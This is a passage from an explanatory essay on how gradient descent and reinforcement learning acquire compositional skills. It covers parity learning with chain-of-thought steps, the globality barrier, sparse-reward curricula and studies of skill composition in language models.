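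One concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that can each be true or false. Each puzzle lists conditions with three ways to satisfy each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies them all. Trying every setting of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method takes time that grows exponentially with *n*, and many other results relied on it.

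In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and one of its internal Claude models had found the central algorithm without human input.

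The models could not have copied these refutations from their training data, because no one had yet refuted the hypothesis. The algorithm is also a deep pattern in the sense used here, since it works on every 3-SAT puzzle, including ones unlike any the models had seen. This is strong evidence that systems built by gradient descent can do much more than repeat familiar answers.

It is weaker evidence about how they do it. A search can find a general procedure without a general understanding of the subject, as evolution did when it produced programs for EQU in Avida. Yudkowsky himself expected shallow systems to prove hard theorems, and mathematics suits a wide search because a computer can check the result. A 3-SAT puzzle includes all the relevant information, so the solver doesn't have to infer a hidden cause.

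Everyday research has fewer of these advantages. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

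Reusing old ideas and stopping too early is roughly what we would expect from systems that have learned many useful patterns but have a limited understanding of when each applies. It could also come from training that rarely rewards good judgement. A correct proof is easy to reward automatically, while deciding which result matters may take an expert hours, and the expert may be wrong. People who understand a subject deeply also do this, particularly when nobody has taught them to do otherwise.

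The two leading models show the risk of relying on test scores to settle this question. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of standard tests, but Fable scored 17 points higher on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Similar scores on familiar tests can therefore hide a large difference on less familiar tasks, just as almost perfect predictions of orbits hid the lack of a law of gravity.

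## What happens when the intermediate steps are missing or are added

Examining a trained model can reveal what it learned, but usually not which intermediate skills it needed to learn first. Researchers can test this by keeping the final task the same and adding or removing the steps that lead to it. If the incremental view is right, networks should often fail when only the complete skill lowers the error, and succeed when intermediate steps that also lower it are added.

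### Recognising shapes before comparing them

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) describes an early experiment of this kind, first published in 2013. Each black-and-white image contained three Tetris-like shapes in various sizes and orientations. The task was to tell whether all three were the same shape.

The researchers divided each image into 64 patches and used a network with two parts. The first part processed each patch separately, and the second combined the results. In one version, they began by training the first part on an intermediate target, identifying the shape in each patch. In the other, a network with the same layout learned only from the final yes-or-no answers. The table gives the error on new images, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

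| Training images | Error with the intermediate target | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Each half of the task was easy to learn by itself, but learning both at once from a single yes-or-no answer was hard. With a label for every patch, the first part of the network learned the shapes in one pass through 40,000 images. Given the identity of each shape directly, an ordinary network quickly learned to compare them without errors.

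The intermediate target helped a lot but wasn't necessary, since a larger network got the error down to 6.7% without it. The layout of that network was also a hint, because the network processed every patch the same way. Most methods without this layout, including ordinary networks, did little better than guessing.

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, later solved the task without either hint. They used newer training methods and a plain network with 98.5% fewer weights than the original experiment's plain network. With 80,000 images, its error was 1%. Even a copy of the original network made some progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data. The original failure was therefore partly due to the training methods of the time.

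Better methods could learn harder tasks, but they still failed on some. Ramapuram and Webb designed a harder task with eight symbols of up to four kinds, in which the network has to tell whether every symbol can be paired with another of its kind. No standard network they tried got more than 92% right after 100 million examples. A network designed to add up the evidence for each kind of symbol across the whole image got 100%, so a suitable design can sometimes replace a missing step. But that network didn't fully solve a version with fourteen symbols.

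### A parity with its steps written out

Parity, where partial knowledge is useless, is a stricter test. Suppose there are eight inputs, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of inputs 2, 3, 5 and 8. In one training example, those four inputs are −1, +1, −1 and −1. Written out, the solution is:

1. Input 2 × input 3 = −1 × +1 = −1
2. Input 5 × input 8 = −1 × −1 = +1
3. Result of step 1 × result of step 2 = −1 × +1 = −1

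Ordinary training data would contain only the eight inputs and the final −1. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) added the results of the earlier steps to each example and trained the network to predict those too. The network saw only the values of these results, here −1 and +1, so it still had to learn which inputs produced them.

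Adding the intermediate steps makes the search much easier. Over many examples, the result of step 1 always equals input 2 × input 3, but it equals the product of any other two inputs only about half the time. The network can learn one pair at a time, which is a leap of 2 no matter how many inputs the parity multiplies. With 64 inputs, of which 32 matter, there are about 1.8 billion billion possible sets of 32. Multiplying in pairs takes 31 steps, and a learner that tried every pair of earlier values at every step would check fewer than 100,000 pairs in total.

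Gradient descent finds the right pair without checking the pairs one by one. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) calculated the slopes in a simple one-layer transformer. The slopes depend on multiplying each step's result by a pair of earlier values and averaging the product over the examples. This average is 1 for the right pair and close to 0 for the others, so training strengthens the connections to the right two values. They proved that, with enough examples and a suitable learning rate, the transformer can learn any such parity in one update.

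Wies and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer the size of BERT. It easily learned the parity of 16 relevant inputs out of 32 when the data included the intermediate steps. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates.

They also proved a much more general result for a simpler kind of network. Such a network can efficiently learn anything that a computer can calculate in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time), provided the training data include the result of every elementary operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these tasks from the final answers alone.

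So whether an ability has a useful halfway form depends partly on the training data. The same parity problem fits the threshold view when the data contain only answers and the incremental view when they also contain the steps. But whoever writes out the steps has to know which inputs matter. These experiments show that gradient descent can learn intermediate steps that someone has supplied, which is easier than discovering them.

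### When most of the steps are right

Kim and Suzuki also trained networks to compute the parity of 8, 16 or 32 relevant inputs out of 64. With 32, the network that learned only from final answers stopped improving almost immediately. Another network received the correct results of all earlier steps when predicting the next one, a method called teacher forcing. Its error on the steps fell steadily, but its final answers were no better than guesses until near the end of training, when they improved quickly.

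A third network also learned from the correct steps, but during training it had to base each prediction on its own earlier results. It got better at the steps, but its final answers were never better than guessing. Kim and Suzuki attribute this to accumulated errors.

Parity is especially sensitive to mistakes, because each one flips the final answer, so a second mistake cancels the first. If mistakes are independent, a network that gets each of 31 steps right 90% of the time gives the correct final answer about 50.05% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy per step, the final answer is correct 77% of the time, and at 99.9%, it is correct 97% of the time.

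The researchers fixed the problem by blocking the later steps until the earlier ones produced informative results. The network learned the pairs first, then the combinations of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. This is a small example of a curriculum, in which training moves from easy problems to hard ones.

### Written steps can be shallow too

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) looked for a general rule for when transformers need written steps. Their measure, the globality degree, is the number of pieces of the input a learner has to consider together to do noticeably better than guessing, given that it also knows how often each piece occurs. Unlike the leap, which applies only to independent inputs, the globality degree also applies to text and other sequences.

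One example is a list of links that form either a single loop or two separate loops of equal size. The task is to tell whether two points are connected. With six points, the links form either one hexagon or two triangles. Any two links on their own are equally likely in both cases, but three links can form a closed triangle, which shows that there are two loops. For loops of 100 points each, a learner has to consider at least 100 links together.

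They conjecture that an ordinary transformer trained from scratch can efficiently start to learn a task only if the globality degree stays fixed as the task grows. They call this obstacle the globality barrier and prove, under certain technical assumptions, that it exists for a version of the loop task. In their experiments, a transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task in 100,000 updates once the smaller loops had seven or more points. The task also became rapidly harder for larger transformers as the loops grew.

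Transformers learned the task easily when the data included a route traced link by link from one of the points. Finding the next link requires only a few pieces of the input, however long the loop is. Space to write notes didn't help by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to transformers that can write intermediate results but get no guidance in training about what to write.

Models did not always learn a general procedure from the traced route, though. A transformer trained on routes of six links was perfect on routes of that length but failed on routes of twelve, even though the total number of points was the same. The rule it had learned was tied to the number of steps, so it was shallow by the test used for multiplication.

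They got around this by hiding all the written results except the latest one, so that the transformer had to apply the same operation each time. It then handled the longer routes. With similar methods, transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits, and one trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits worked on 18-digit numbers. Supplying the steps made the tasks learnable, but whether the network learned a reusable procedure depended on how it used them.

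### Rewards that never arrive

Language models now learn much of their step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning, without anyone writing the steps for them. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

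If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.064% |

In the last row, the model would need about 1,560 batches of 64 attempts, on average, for each batch that contained a success.

Rewards for intermediate steps can close this gap. Suppose a model gets each of a task's five steps right 1 time in 10, so it completes the whole task 1 time in 100,000. If training also rewards the first step, almost every batch contains a success to learn from. Once the model has mastered that step, it is ten times as likely to complete the task, and it can be rewarded for the second step as often as it was for the first at the start.

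Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using a benchmark called DELTA. One set of problems involved writing programs for an imaginary robot factory in a language the researchers invented. A model with about 4 billion weights solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. It made no progress when training rewarded only programs that passed every test. When training instead rewarded the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions.

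The researchers then started with partial credit and switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. Then the share rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Partial credit had made complete solutions just common enough for the second reward to work.

Easier problems can serve the same purpose. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a task in which a model must apply four operations in sequence to a string of letters. Reinforcement learning alone left its accuracy below 3%. A warm-up on composed examples raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then brought it to about 50%, with half as much training as the failed run.

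*Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs also did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the separate problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The researchers had to supply the harder problems here, whereas in hide-and-seek the agents' opponents supplied them as the agents improved.

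### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A model trained in this way might learn something new, or it might only become more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with many attempts at each problem.

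The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45% and the base model's is 6%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first.

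Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models produce good solutions more often without adding new kinds of reasoning, and sometimes narrows what a model can do. They checked the base models' successes on hard problems by hand and found that they were mostly not lucky guesses. They also found that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

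Gradient descent on text had built those abilities in the base model. Later training strengthened something already there, as in the lottery-ticket view, but this is no evidence that the abilities came from lucky starting weights.

Training a smaller model on long solutions written by a stronger one did extend what it could do. It solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. As with the parities, the training data contained steps that the learner had not produced itself.

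DELTA is the clearest challenge to the conclusion of Yue and colleagues, because the base model failed all 128 attempts at each problem and the trained model solved every problem. In principle, training could still have amplified a very rare success. If the base model had a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt on each of the 100 test problems, it would fail all 12,800 attempts 88% of the time. But calling such a rare success an existing ability explains little about how the model came to solve the problems reliably.

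Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether language models can build new skills from old ones. They taught the models individual operations on strings but held back combinations of them. For example, if *g* repeats the last letter of a word and *f* reverses the word, then *f*(*g*(cat)) is "ttac". After reinforcement learning, the models could apply operations in combinations they had not been taught, and this ability carried over to new settings. The paper recommends teaching basic skills first and then using reinforcement learning to build more advanced ones.

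Other experiments show that models don't automatically learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning nearly always failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills improved performance on combined tasks much less. These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues if training has to reward the combination itself.

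*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with them. In its experiment, a model learned to solve small problems in a finite number system, similar to arithmetic on a clock. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five such problems. It improved substantially if its earlier training had included chains of two. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems.

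The length of the chains may explain part of the difference. A model that can't yet carry a result from one problem to the next will almost never complete a chain of three, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Combining two operations is a smaller step. The language models that Yuan and colleagues used may also have learned something about chaining operations from ordinary text and code.

The order of training also seems to matter. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), training a model on about 18,000 examples of the component skills prepared it well for reinforcement learning on the combined task, while training on the same number of examples of the combined task prepared it poorly. The component skills therefore acted as intermediate skills.

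By late 2026, the dispute had become less about whether reinforcement learning can ever add abilities and more about when it does. *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) argues that not every gain comes from making existing solutions more frequent. A model that has never produced a complete solution may still have all the parts. On this account, success depends on which parts the model has and what prevents it from combining them.

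Planning may be one of the harder parts to improve. *Primitives and Paths* cites experiments from 2025 in which reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew, while weak planning still limited them on unfamiliar problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found a related pattern in a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned solutions with two similar halves, such as (3 + 5) × (4 − 1) = 24, before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble with forms like 2 × (3 × (5 − 1)) = 24. This may be partly because a model that writes from left to right must write "2 ×" before it has written the calculation that makes this a good start.

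### Where the steps come from outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, researchers knew the solution and chose the steps. But the incremental view is right only if ordinary data contain enough steps for models to learn skills such as planning, or if models can make up for the missing steps.

Gülçehre and Bengio suggested that people face the same problem. They thought that someone learning alone is unlikely to discover very abstract ideas, and that people learn them through hints from others. Text preserves many of these hints, but some are missing.

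The parity example shows roughly how much harder learning becomes when steps are skipped. With all the steps written out, the first one combines two of the 64 inputs, which gives 2,016 possible pairs. If the text left out every other level of the calculation, the first written step would combine four inputs, with about 635,000 possible sets. If it gave only every third level, the first step would combine eight inputs, with about 4.4 billion possible sets. Learning may still be practical with a few gaps, but slightly longer ones make it impractical. Wies and colleagues left open whether a small, fixed number of written steps could be enough for a long parity. Nobody knows how long the gaps in ordinary text are for a skill like planning.

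Language models can now supply some of the missing steps. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the manual for Craftax, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*, and proposes a series of skills. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the player first has to collect wood, build a table, make a wooden pickaxe and mine some stone. For each skill, the language model specifies what the player needs beforehand and writes a program that rewards success. A separate network then learns to perform the skill through reinforcement learning. After the first successes, the language model corrects its description of the skill based on what happened.

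The system collected diamonds in 88% of games in a simpler version of Craftax, nearly twice the rate of the best competing method. In the full game, it reached an area called the Gnomish Mines 9% of the time, and the other methods never did. All the methods had the same final goals, so the intermediate skills probably explain much of the difference. But the system also had other advantages, such as being able to restart practice from a saved point in the game.

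However, the language model had a manual written by people and a simulator in which the network could safely fail many times. Its success is good evidence that a model can turn written knowledge into a sequence of exercises, but weaker evidence that a model could find the intermediate steps in a field where nobody has described them.
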